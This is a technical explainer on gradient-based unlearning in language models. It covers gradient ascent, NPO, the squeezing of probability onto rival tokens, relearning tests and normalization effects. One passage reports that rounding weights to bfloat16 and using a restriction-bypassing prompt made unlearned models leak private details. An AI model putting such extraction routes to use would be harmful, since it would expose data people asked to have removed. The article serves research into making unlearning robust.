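# Cheap ways to lower forget-text likelihood in language model unlearning

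## What gradient-based unlearning asks a model to do

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on some of its data. For large language models, the demand comes from people who want their private records removed, publishers who object to a model that can recite their books, and developers who do not want a model to help anyone build a weapon. Training a new model without the unwanted texts would remove their influence exactly, but it costs far too much to do on request. Researchers therefore adjust the trained model's weights, using a forget set of texts that the model should forget and a retain set of texts on which it should behave as before.

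The gradient-based unlearning methods covered here all lower the probability that the model gives to the forget set. A small, generic change to the model's computation can do this while leaving nearly everything the model learned in place.

### From text to probabilities

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it predicts the next one. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a raw score, the logit. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

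$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose only three tokens compete to complete "The World Health Organization was founded in", and "1948" has a logit of 4, "1949" a logit of 2 and "1950" a logit of 1. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Adding the same number to all three logits leaves these probabilities unchanged, but doubling the logits raises the probability of "1948" to 0.98. The probability of "1948" can also drop while its own logit stays at 4. If only the logit of "1949" changes, rising from 2 to 6, the probability of "1948" falls to 0.12.

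Ordinary training minimizes the prediction loss, which is the negative log of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over the text. Gradient descent computes how the loss changes with each weight, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that share a running vector at each token position. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Every layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back. Attention layers carry information from one position to another, while MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) work on each position separately. After the last layer the model normalizes the vector $h$ and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token:

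$$z = W\,\mathrm{norm}(h)$$

In Llama models and many others, the normalization divides $h$ by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. The logits therefore depend on the direction of the final vector but not its length. Because of the division, adding a large vector to the stream also shrinks the contribution of everything else in it to the normalized result.

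Interpretability researchers place factual recall mainly in the MLP layers, especially those in the middle of the stack. In their account, an MLP layer works somewhat like a lookup table. When the residual stream at a subject's name matches a stored pattern, the layer adds a vector that carries facts about the subject, and later attention layers move the relevant fact to the position where the model needs it. This account is approximate. *SoK*, a survey by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), describes controlled experiments in which unlearning worked equally well when it changed randomly selected regions of the weights. The account may be wrong about where facts are stored, or the unlearning may never have altered the stored facts, whichever weights it changed.

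### Three training objectives

Gradient ascent (GA) takes the ordinary prediction loss on the forget set and pushes it up. Written as something to minimize, with $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to text $y$ after prompt $x$, the objective is:

$$L_{\mathrm{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \mathrm{forget}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

Used alone, gradient ascent soon damages the whole model. Gradient difference adds an ordinary training term on the retain set, with a weight $\lambda$:

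$$L_{\mathrm{GD}} = L_{\mathrm{GA}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \mathrm{retain}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

In their unlearning benchmark *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) set $\lambda$ to 1 and drew one random retain example for each forget example. A common variant replaces the retain term with a penalty on how far the model's predictions on retain texts move from the original model's.

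Even with a retain term, gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, since a log-probability can fall without limit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, proposed a bounded replacement. Negative preference optimization (NPO) compares the current model with a frozen copy of the original, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \mathrm{forget}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

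Its gradient for one example is the gradient ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

At the start the two models agree and $W$ equals 1, so NPO begins as plain gradient ascent. As the text becomes unlikely, $W$ shrinks toward zero at a rate that depends on $\beta$. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, another unlearning benchmark, fixed $\beta$ at 0.1, where $W$ falls to one half only when the probability of the whole text has dropped to about 1/59,000 of its original level. In a twenty-token answer, this requires each token to fall only to about 58% of its original probability.

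Since $W$ is a single number per example, NPO changes the size of each forget text's gradient but not its direction. Like the gradient ascent loss, the NPO forget loss depends on the model only through $\pi_\theta(y|x)$, the probability of the forget text. Two models that give the forget set the same probabilities therefore have the same forget loss, even if one has lost the facts and the other has kept them but masks them. The retain term narrows the choice between such models, but only through their outputs on retain texts. Ren and colleagues similarly describe the gradient ascent objective as increasing the output error when a forget prompt appears.

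Neither loss targets the probability that a retrained model would give. A retrained model that had never read a particular news article would still predict most of its words fairly well, but both forget losses keep decreasing as the probability of the text falls to zero. Lee and colleagues treat this overshoot as a privacy failure, because an abnormally high loss on a text is a clue that the text was in the training data.

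Maini and colleagues point out that the correct answer may become less likely after unlearning but remain the most likely one, so a model that always picks its top token still gives it. They also describe the reverse case, an "illusion of forgetting", where the model's top answer becomes wrong while the true answer keeps its old probability.

### The 2023 case for gradient ascent

Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) gave practical reasons for the method in *Large Language Model Unlearning*. It needs only examples of unwanted text, which are easier to collect than examples of good answers. It takes about as much computation as fine-tuning (a short further round of training), while methods that need second derivatives of the loss take too much at this scale. They also argued that a large model has enough capacity to tolerate a crude update that would ruin a small classifier.

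These reasons drew on an older intuition, which Zhang and colleagues restate, that if a model learned a text by gradient descent, gradient ascent on the same text should approximately undo the learning. Ascent only loosely reverses training, because it starts from the finished weights and follows the gradient from there. It does not retrace the original training, which mixed the forget texts with an enormous amount of other material.

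Yao and colleagues applied gradient ascent on harmful responses to OPT-1.3B, a small open model. After about 200 batches, the loss on those responses had passed 60, but the model still answered harmful prompts harmfully. After about 1,000 batches, the harmful answers had stopped, but the model also produced nonsense in reply to ordinary questions. Their stated aim was to stop unwanted outputs, and they explicitly did not try to match a retrained model. The argument was reasonable for that aim, but it gives much less support to using the same losses for privacy or hazardous knowledge, where what remains in the weights also matters.

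Gradient-based unlearning methods are still in use. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, lists gradient ascent, gradient difference and preference-style objectives among the weight-based methods. It notes that these methods all assume a model's output distribution on held-out questions is enough to show what knowledge remains in the model.

### Suppression, removal and the relearning test

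An unlearning method can suppress knowledge, leaving it in the weights but no longer expressed, or remove it from the weights. Ren and colleagues classify methods by which of the two they are meant to do. They put gradient ascent and NPO in the removal group but conclude that in practice such methods suppress knowledge. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would go further and reserve the term "unlearning" for deletion that leaves a model approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without the data, with other names for everything else.

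*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines exactly what it means to unlearn a single fact, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer, 1948, if the unlearned weights would not be predictably different had the true answer been 1949. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights $U(\theta)$ and the answer $Y$ is zero, or $I(U(\theta);Y)=0$. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from the rest of the training data.

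Researchers can't compute this quantity directly for a real model, so they use a relearning test. They fine-tune the unlearned model briefly and see how much of the forgotten material returns. Fast recovery suggests that the material was never removed. But fine-tuning on the forgotten facts may teach them again, so Deeb and Roger split the facts into two independent groups, unlearn both, retrain on one, and test on the other. Any fact that returns in the second group must have still been in the weights.

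The standard benchmarks supply the material for such tests:

- TOFU consists of 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-answer pairs each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then have it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors.
- MUSE uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, and checks both word-for-word recital and answers to questions about the content.
- WMDP, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced, has several thousand multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry.

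In TOFU and MUSE, the model learns the forget material through fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, whereas WMDP concerns knowledge from pretraining, the long first phase on general text. Deeb and Roger compared the two cases on Llama 3 8B, using gradient difference, training on wrong answers, and RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal activations on hazardous text. On facts from pretraining, including a filtered version of WMDP, retraining the unlearned model restored at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. On random birthdays taught by fine-tuning, the figure stayed below 35% for gradient difference and wrong answers but remained high for RMU. The study covered only one fine-tuned dataset, but the gap suggests that benchmarks like TOFU make some methods look more effective than they are.

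The retraining test does detect suppression when the facts are known to remain in the weights. Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays with the second half of its layers frozen, then applied gradient difference with the first half frozen, so unlearning could not change the layers that had learned the facts. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays quickly brought it back to 83%.

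A failed recovery is harder to interpret. If a model masked each fact in a different place, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. The result also depends on the retraining text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports a TOFU experiment in which, after 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on texts about the same topic recovered nothing, while texts with similar sentence structure brought back the forgotten keywords after a few updates. A model may also fail to recover because unlearning has broken it. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports this after some long series of unlearning requests, when accuracy on both the forget and retain sets stayed low after relearning. After a single request to Yi-6B, one pass over the forget set brought accuracy back to about 77% for gradient ascent with a retain penalty, compared with 78.9% before unlearning.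 That pass used the forget texts themselves, so some of the gain may come from teaching the model the facts again. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) uses a stricter test, fine-tuning on related paragraphs that omit the answers, and recovery levelled off within two passes.

### Cheap routes and rival explanations

If the facts mostly survive, training must have lowered the forget probability some other way. There are three known routes, each of which can leave the stored facts where they are:

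- An update can raise the logits of rival tokens, which compete with the forget token at the same position and take over its share of the probability.
- An update can change the size of the logits or of the internal activations, which reshapes the probabilities without altering what the model has stored.
- An update can add one fixed direction to the residual stream whenever forget-like text appears, and so steer the output away from the answer.

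Researchers disagree about why the optimizer finds these routes before it removes anything. One explanation is that the loss depends only on the probability of the forget text, so any route that lowers that probability also lowers the loss. If so, a better objective should fix the problem. Another explanation is that forget examples share a topic, a format and much of their phrasing. Weight updates that act on the representations of these shared features lower the loss on all the examples at once, while erasing a single fact lowers it on only a few. If so, a new loss would not help much unless it also changed which parts of the model are updated.

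The remaining explanation is that unlearning suppresses knowledge quickly but removes it slowly, and training stops before the removal happens. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee et al., 2026) found these two stages in transformers pretrained on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped generating the deleted rules, but their internal representations of those rules stayed intact until orders of magnitude more training steps had passed. The experiment used ordinary fine-tuning with no forget loss, so it doesn't show whether gradient ascent or NPO would reach the slow stage before wrecking the model.

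## Lowering a token's probability by raising its rivals

The probabilities at each position sum to one, so whatever a forget token loses must go to other tokens. Gradient ascent directly raises the logits of tokens that already compete with the forget token, and it raises the strongest competitor's logit the most.

### The gradient on the logits

Take one position in a forget text and let $y$ be the token that actually comes next. The softmax formula gives its log-probability as

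$$\log p_y = z_y - \log\sum_u e^{z_u}$$

Raising $z_y$ raises the first term one for one. It also enlarges the sum, whose logarithm grows at the rate $p_y$. Raising the logit of a rival $j$ affects only the sum, at the rate $p_j$. So

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_y} = 1-p_y, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_j} = -p_j$$

Gradient ascent on the prediction loss is gradient descent on $\log p_y$, where $y$ is the forget token. A step of size $\eta$ therefore lowers that token's logit by $\eta(1-p_y)$ and raises each rival's logit by $\eta p_j$. The increases sum to the decrease because the rivals' probabilities sum to $1-p_y$. *SIEVE* (2026), an unlearning method for models that handle images and text, relies on the same derivation, which applies at every position the forget loss covers. NPO multiplies all these changes by one weight per text, so it raises the rivals' logits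 in the same proportions.

Suppose the forget token has probability 0.60 and four rivals, A to D, have 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01. With $\eta = 1$, the first step lowers the forget token's logit by 0.40 and raises the rivals' logits by 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01. Repeating the step gives these probabilities:

| Steps | Forget token | Rival A | Rival B | Rival C | Rival D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
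| 0 | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.454 | 0.363 | 0.125 | 0.047 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.267 | 0.528 | 0.143 | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.714 | 0.132 | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.856 | 0.088 | 0.026 | 0.006 |

After two steps, rival A is the model's top answer. If the forget token's logit had fallen by the same amount but the rivals' logits had not changed, the forget token's probability would be 0.368 instead of 0.267. The rest of the drop comes from the increase in the rivals' logits.

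The gradient lowers the forget token's logit and raises its rivals' logits at the same time. It always pushes the forget token's logit at least as hard as any single rival's, because $1-p_y$ is the sum of all the rivals' probabilities. These numbers describe the gradient at the logits, but training changes the weights, which determine how much each logit actually moves.

The gradient on a forget token's logit is smallest where the model predicts the text best. At $p_y = 0.98$, a unit step lowers the logit by only 0.02 and leaves the token's probability at about 0.979. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) makes the same point about the start of gradient ascent, when the model's predictions differ little from the forget text because the model already fits that text. The gradient's size grows toward 1 as the token becomes less likely, so plain gradient ascent pushes hardest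 on tokens it has already suppressed.

### Why the strongest rival wins

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, analyzed this process in a simplified model that keeps the final hidden vector $h$ fixed and trains only the output matrix. One step then moves the logits by the amounts derived above, multiplied by the squared length of $h$. The table is this model with the combined step size set to 1. If $\eta$ now stands for the combined step size, a rival's probability after one step is

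$$p_j' = \frac{p_j\,e^{\eta p_j}}{Z}, \qquad Z = p_y e^{-\eta(1-p_y)} + \sum_{k\neq y} p_k e^{\eta p_k}$$

A rival gains probability only if $\eta p_j$ exceeds $\log Z$. The strongest rival always meets this condition, because $Z$ is a weighted average of factors no larger than that rival's. Weaker rivals may lose probability even while their logits rise. In the third step of the table, $\log Z$ is about 0.23, so rival B, at 0.143, starts to lose probability.

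Ren proves that the penalized token always loses probability and the strongest rival always gains it. He also describes how likely tokens usually gain while unlikely ones lose, though often only the strongest rival gains when the distribution is already peaked. The squeeze tends to be more severe the less likely the penalized token was before the update. This happens because the exponential function is steepest at the largest logit, so raising that logit enlarges the softmax denominator more than raising any other.

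In unlearning, the last tendency makes the squeeze worse as training continues. A memorized text starts out likely, and every successful update makes it less so. If gradient ascent continues after the text has become unlikely, its steps are therefore the ones that concentrate probability on one token most strongly.

The squeeze also accumulates across examples. In Ren's account, ordinary training raises different tokens for different texts, which flattens the distribution. Penalties may also fall on different tokens, but each one shifts probability toward whichever token is currently most likely, so their effects add up. Ren tested this with a vocabulary of 16 tokens, random fixed vectors in place of contexts, and random training sequences. Ordinary training alone flattened the predicted distributions, and adding equally strong penalties on other random sequences made them more peaked.

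In language models, Ren studied direct preference optimization (DPO), from which NPO descends. DPO raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones, but late in training the probability of both fell. A sequence built from the model's top token at each position gained probability throughout training, even though it was not necessarily grammatical. To test the explanation, Ren first fine-tuned a model on the rejected answers, so that they were no longer unlikely when DPO began. The probability of the top-token sequence then dropped sharply at the start of DPO, and after four epochs ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to the baseline's 69% of the time.

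The simplified model leaves out changes to the hidden vector, which every layer of a real transformer can alter. It explains which tokens gain probability at the output but not which layers change.

### Squeezing in unlearned models

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, applied the term "squeezing effect" from fine-tuning research to unlearning. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to forget 10% of TOFU's fictitious authors, then read the text it generated by always picking the most likely token.

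Asked which language the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes in, the model answered before unlearning that she "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience." After NPO, TOFU's probability score for that answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and the word overlap with the original answer fell from 1.00 to 0.20, but the model still answered, "She mainly writes in English." Gradient ascent failed differently. When asked about the professions of another author's parents, the model repeated the word "always" until it reached its output limit, and every score for remaining knowledge was zero.

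Two answers could be flukes, so Li and colleagues used beam search, a procedure that keeps several likely continuations at once, to collect varied answers from the original model. They sorted the answers by probability into the top 20%, the next 40% and the bottom 40%, and had another language model judge how closely each group matched the original answers in meaning. The most likely group came closest. After NPO, the model's answers fell between the top and middle groups in similarity, and they were considerably closer to the originals than the answers of a model retrained without the forgotten authors.

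During unlearning with either gradient ascent or NPO, the most likely group at first gained probability while the target answers lost it. The gain later disappeared under gradient ascent, as the model broke down, but persisted under NPO. A plausible reason is that NPO's fading weight leaves the model in the phase where rephrasings dominate.

Whether NPO makes the model paraphrase or collapse can depend on the retain term. *ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied NPO to Llama-2-7b-chat on the same TOFU split. GPT-4o rated the fluency of the model's answers about forgotten authors at 3.76 out of 5 when the retain term kept its predictions close to the original model's, but at 1.25 when the retain term was ordinary training on retain texts.

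### From the runner-up to random tokens

Xu and colleagues call the effect a "probability seesaw". They compared the five most likely tokens before and after unlearning on KnowUnDo, a set of questions about private details that GPT-4 generated. Before unlearning, Llama-2-7b-chat spread its probability over several plausible tokens. After NPO, the original runner-up, which can itself be sensitive, became the top token. Gradient ascent went further, suppressing each new top token in turn until probability ended up on unrelated tokens.

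In gemma-2-2b-it, nearly all the probability was on a single token. Suppressing it left a flatter distribution over random tokens, and no meaningful runner-up took over in between. This fits the logit gradient, since if a forget token has probability 0.96 and four rivals have 0.01 each, all four rise equally. Real rivals are never exactly tied, and further steps would amplify any small lead, but the near-tie lasts longest where the model was most certain. A very confident model may therefore skip the paraphrase stage, even if its stored knowledge is no more damaged than that of a model with several good alternatives.

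Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, found a third pattern in models that had unlearned biosecurity texts from WMDP. After gradient ascent and NPO, the distribution over the first token of an answer was extremely peaked, and the highest logits often belonged to rare or irrelevant tokens. They also gave the models multiple-choice questions with an added option E, "I don't know". The models often chose E, but they did so about as often when its text was a remark about the weather in California. When the position of the added option was shuffled, models unlearned with NPO picked it 19% of the time when its text was "I don't know" and 18% when it wasn't, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

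The gradient at a single position can't explain why a rare token becomes dominant, because the token has almost no probability there and the forget loss barely raises its logit. A more likely cause is that the model uses the same weights for all the forget texts. An update that raises one token in every context lowers the probability of all these texts at once, even if the token fits none of them. This would also explain the repeated "always". In Ren's two-token experiment, negative updates concentrate probability in this way, but the experiment doesn't show why the probability would go to a rare token.

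### When a paraphrase shows that the fact survived

The forget loss scores each token given the original words before it, so it penalizes "English" after "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in" but not after "She mainly writes in". Making "She" more likely as the first word lowers the probability of the whole original sentence and lets the model state the same fact in different words. If nobody could guess the fact, its appearance in the reworded answer is strong evidence that the weights still contain it.

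English is weak evidence by that standard, because a model that had never read about Hsiao might well guess it. A rephrased answer that still made Takashi Nakamura's father a mechanic and his mother a florist would be much better evidence, as would an email address that still appeared when the sentence around it changed. Comparing the answers with a retrained model's helps account for guessing across many questions, since a retrained model can also guess languages and professions. NPO's answers were closer to the originals than the retrained model's, which suggests that specific information remained. The comparison doesn't show how many facts survived, because the judge scored similarity of meaning, and an answer can match the original's topic and tone without its key detail.

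Substitution at the fact itself is much weaker evidence. If "1949" overtakes "1948" as the year the World Health Organization was founded, the model may have lost the date, or it may have kept the date and raised a rival above it. The answer margin, the log-probability of the correct token minus that of its strongest rival, measures how far the correct answer has fallen behind, but a negative margin alone does not distinguish the two cases.

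Unreadable output doesn't prove that a model has forgotten the text. Xu and colleagues converted their unlearned models from float16 to bfloat16, a number format that stores each weight less precisely. Their forgetting score, the share of answers that omit the key details or contradict them, fell by 9.7% for gradient ascent and 18.2% for NPO. Most completions were still unreadable, but some now leaked the private details. A prompt designed to bypass the model's restrictions lowered the scores by 5.0% and 9.1%, respectively. Rounding the weights can't add private details to a model, so the leaked details must have remained after unlearning.

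### Penalizing the rivals as well

If probability moves to the model's next-best answers, one response is to penalize those too. Li and colleagues call this bootstrapping, since the model's own confident predictions, its "beliefs", supply the extra material to forget. Their token-level version replaces the single forget token with a mixture:

$$t = (1-\lambda)\,e_y + \lambda q$$

Here $e_y$ puts all its weight on the forget token, and $q$ is the model's current distribution, restricted to its $k$ most likely tokens and rescaled to sum to one. The loss lowers each token's log-probability in proportion to the token's weight in $t$.

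A descent step changes the logit of token $v$ by $\eta(p_v - t_v)$. (The theorem in the paper prints its first two lines with the sign of ordinary training, but its last line agrees with this.) For a rival among the top $k$, that comes to

$$\eta\,p_v\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{M}\right)$$

where $M$ is the total probability of those $k$ tokens. The extra penalty weakens the upward push on rivals, but it reverses the push only if $\lambda$ is larger than $M$. In the five-token example, with the top three tokens and $\lambda = 0.5$, one step takes rival A from 0.25 to 0.305 instead of 0.363. The forget token also falls more slowly, to 0.525 instead of 0.454.

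That calculation covers one position and leaves out the temperature, an optional setting that smooths $q$. In Li and colleagues' training runs, the probabilities of the target answers and the most likely alternatives both fell steadily. Their more direct sequence-level version samples several confident answers to each forget prompt and adds them in full to the forget set. Training then pushes down the probability of "She mainly writes in English" as well as that of the original sentence. This version can also resample during training, which helps because suppressing one set of answers makes others the most likely.

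The measured gains are modest. On the 10% TOFU split with the one-billion-parameter model, a combined score for forgetting and retained ability was 0.58 for NPO, 0.59 for the token version and 0.61 for the sequence version, against 0.64 for retraining. With an eight-billion-parameter model, the gap between NPO and the sequence version shrank to 0.01. On the 1% split, that model scored 0.44 with NPO and 0.49 with the sequence version, both far from the 0.62 of retraining. A language-model judge also rated the bootstrapped models' answers as more natural and less similar to the originals. These tests measure only outputs, so they show that the models produce fewer paraphrases but not whether the facts are gone.

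In a related approach, *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) suppresses a small share of the tokens with the highest logits, for example the top 5%, whether or not they match the forget text. This moves the model away from the sensitive content if those tokens carry it. The paper argues that if they don't, lowering so few tokens in a huge vocabulary is unlikely to promote anything harmful. The probability taken from these tokens still shifts to others, though, and the more of the plausible tokens a method suppresses, the more it relies on the retain term to keep the output readable.

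Xu and colleagues' ReLearn fine-tunes the model on replacement answers instead of directly suppressing the old ones. The new answers are relevant but deliberately vague, such as saying that fans can use "conventional electronic communication channels." On TOFU, ReLearn's fluency score on forgotten questions was 4.76 out of 5. The method still works by raising the logits of rival tokens, which lowers the old answer's probability without requiring the model to lose the stored fact.

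### Lowering only the forget token's logit

The opposite response is to stop the loss from rewarding higher rivals at all. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, tried this as one of dozens of components for unlearning that survives relearning. They worried that ordinary cross-entropy, the prediction loss under its usual technical name, drowns out an unwanted capability instead of erasing it. Their selective logit loss skips softmax and lowers the raw logit of the forget token relative to the average logit:

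$$L = z_y - \frac{1}{V}\sum_i z_i$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. Their text describes this average, but the formula they print subtracts the sum of the logits. The difference matters. Adding the same constant $c$ to every logit, which has no effect on the probabilities, also leaves the version with the average unchanged, but it changes the version with the sum by $c(1-V)$. A model could then lower the printed loss indefinitely by raising every logit together, without forgetting anything.

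With the average, the gradient is $1-1/V$ on the forget token and $-1/V$ on every other token. In a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the rivals' logits barely move, and they all move equally. This removes the extra lift for strong rivals, but the probability the forget token loses still goes to its rivals in proportion to what they already had. In the worked example, by the time the forget token has fallen to about 0.10, rival A has 0.56 under the selective loss and 0.71 under gradient ascent, so it is the top answer in both cases. The gradient on the forget token also stays constant under the selective loss, whereas under gradient ascent it is weak when the model predicts the token confidently and strong when the token is unlikely. The selective loss has no floor, so it keeps lowering a token that has already become improbable.

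Sondej and colleagues report that the loss sometimes beat both cross-entropy and an entropy-based loss but was "not very reliable across datasets", and they do not explain why. Their final method used cross-entropy for most experiments and the entropy loss for WMDP. They tried to unlearn cruelty using answers about animal abuse as the forget set and harmless answers from the same collection as the retain set. Replacing the selective loss with cross-entropy had the biggest effect in that experiment.

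One possible cause is that forget and retain texts share tokens. Kim, Shen and colleagues (*Break the Output Geometry for Large Language Model Unlearning*, ICML 2026) found that the way a token's logit builds up through the layers depends more on which token the model is about to produce than on the question it is answering. The logit of token $k$ is the dot product $u_k \cdot h$, where $u_k$ is that token's row of the output matrix and $h$ is the hidden state, so only the part of $h$ along $u_k$ contributes. Kim and colleagues observed that hidden states that produce the same token differ only in directions perpendicular to $u_k$, and they call the surface containing these states the same-output plane.

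A gradient step on the output matrix shows what goes wrong. Lowering the forget token's logit for a forget state $h_f$ changes $u_k$ by $-\eta(1-p_y)h_f$. For a retained text with final state $h_r$, the logit of the same token then falls by

$$\eta(1-p_y)\,(h_f \cdot h_r)$$

If both states lie on the same-output plane, they have the same component along $u_k$, which adds a positive amount to $h_f \cdot h_r$. Unlearning therefore lowers the token's logit in retained sentences that correctly end in it, whatever their topic. Kim and colleagues propose keeping the plane fixed and moving only the forget state off it, along $u_k$. They report a better balance between forgetting and retention on TOFU.

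This would fit the pattern in Sondej and colleagues' experiments. Python code and Wikipedia articles, a pair they used elsewhere, share relatively few characteristic tokens, while cruel and harmless answers to questions in the same collection use mostly the same English words. Nobody has tested whether this overlap made the selective loss unreliable.

*TULIP* (2026) applies a similar idea inside the network. For each forget input, it estimates the layer at which the answer forms and reduces the hidden state's component along the answer's row of the output matrix. But the layer where one input's answer forms may, for another input, only pass along an answer that formed earlier, so the method needs a retain term that keeps the hidden states on retain texts near their original values at every layer.

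Some tokens are safer to suppress than others. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) defines a token's retain conflict as the lowest remaining penalty for driving its forget loss to the minimum while keeping performance on the retain set. A fictitious author's birthplace should have low conflict, while common function words should have high conflict, since no model can stop predicting them and still write normally. The method uses this difference to learn a weight for each token. Its theoretical guarantee assumes that low-conflict and high-conflict tokens separate cleanly. That is doubtful for an answer like "English", which is sensitive in one sentence and routine in many others.

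Lowering an answer's probability may also stop the model from using the answer when someone supplies it. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) describes suppression that spreads to any setting where the answer is a candidate, including prompts that contain it. A retrained model could easily copy the answer from the prompt.

Still, the context matters as well as the token. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on the MUDMAN work, gives the example of unlearning "The capital of France is Paris". This also unlearned "The capital of Italy is Rome", about 75% as strongly, although Rome was never the forget token. Simply lowering the logit of "Paris" everywhere would have made the false completion "The capital of Italy is Paris" less likely, but it did not become less likely. The model would not have produced that sentence anyway, so it lies off the same-output plane and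 the result doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues. A more direct test would be a true sentence that ends in "Paris" but isn't about capitals, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris".

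## Lowering it by making logits or activations larger

An update can also scale all the logits up or down together, or increase the norm of the activations that produce them. Both changes are cruder than raising a competing token's logit. They don't depend on what a text is about, so they can't erase a fact, but they can change the forget loss a lot.

### Scaling every logit at once

Suppose an update multiplies every logit by a positive number $a$. The log-probability of the forget token $y$ becomes

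$$\log p_y = a z_y - \log\sum_u e^{a z_u}$$

and its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial a} = z_y - \sum_u p_u z_u$$

The sum on the right is the average logit, with each token counted in proportion to its current probability. The highest logit is never below this average, so scaling up cannot lower a forget token that leads. It works only once a rival is ahead. With two tokens whose logits are 2 and 3, the forget token's probability depends on the scale like this:

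| Scale $a$ | Forget token ahead (3 against 2) | Forget token behind (2 against 3) |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 |

With more than two tokens, scaling up the logits may first raise the probability of a forget token that is slightly less likely than the top token. For example, if the forget token has probability 0.30, the top token has 0.31 and 39 other tokens have 0.01 each, doubling the logits raises the forget token to 0.47, because probability moves from the unlikely tokens to the two likely ones. Further scaling eventually drives the forget token's probability toward zero.

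The answer margin is the difference between two logits, so scaling multiplies it by $a$ and never changes its sign. A model that always picks its top token therefore gives the same answers at every scale.

Shrinking the scale $a$ lowers a leading token's probability, but the distribution becomes uniform as $a$ approaches zero. With a vocabulary of 128,000, each token then has a prediction loss of about 11.8, and flattening cannot raise the loss further. Yao and colleagues' forget loss of more than 60 on OPT-1.3B must have come from something else, since uniform guessing over that model's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8.

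The derivative suggests that gradient ascent on a text the model knows well should first flatten the distribution, while the forget tokens are the most likely, and then sharpen it once other tokens become more likely. Sharpening can lower the log-likelihood without limit.

In *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025) use a forget loss that deliberately flattens the logits toward a uniform distribution. They require the retain loss to stay within a set margin of its original value, and their algorithm increases the weight on the retain term whenever the loss exceeds that limit. They argue that cross-entropy makes sense only as a loss to minimize, because it is an upper bound on the error rate. Lowering the bound limits errors, but raising it doesn't guarantee more of them. However, a model retrained without the forget set would not guess uniformly either.

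### How normalization drowns a fact

The final normalization divides the residual stream by its size. Suppose the stream at the answer position has length 10, and an update adds an unrelated, orthogonal vector of length 30. The new length is $\sqrt{10^2+30^2}\approx 31.6$, so everything that was already in the stream now reaches the output at 10/31.6, or 0.316, of its former size. This includes the part that carries the fact, even though the update did not change that part.

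If the output matrix maps the added vector to almost nothing, the effect is the same as setting $a$ to 0.316, which is a big change in a large vocabulary. For example, a token whose logit is 16 above those of 128,000 others, all tied, has probability 0.986 before the update and about 0.0012 after it. The model would then almost never produce the token when sampling, but would still produce it every time if it always picked the most likely token.

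In Llama and similar models, each attention and MLP layer also normalizes its own input, so a large vector added early shrinks everything else that later layers read. If an MLP layer recalls a fact by matching a pattern in the residual stream, the match becomes weaker. Because the layer is nonlinear, it may then not add the fact at all, which can change the top answer.

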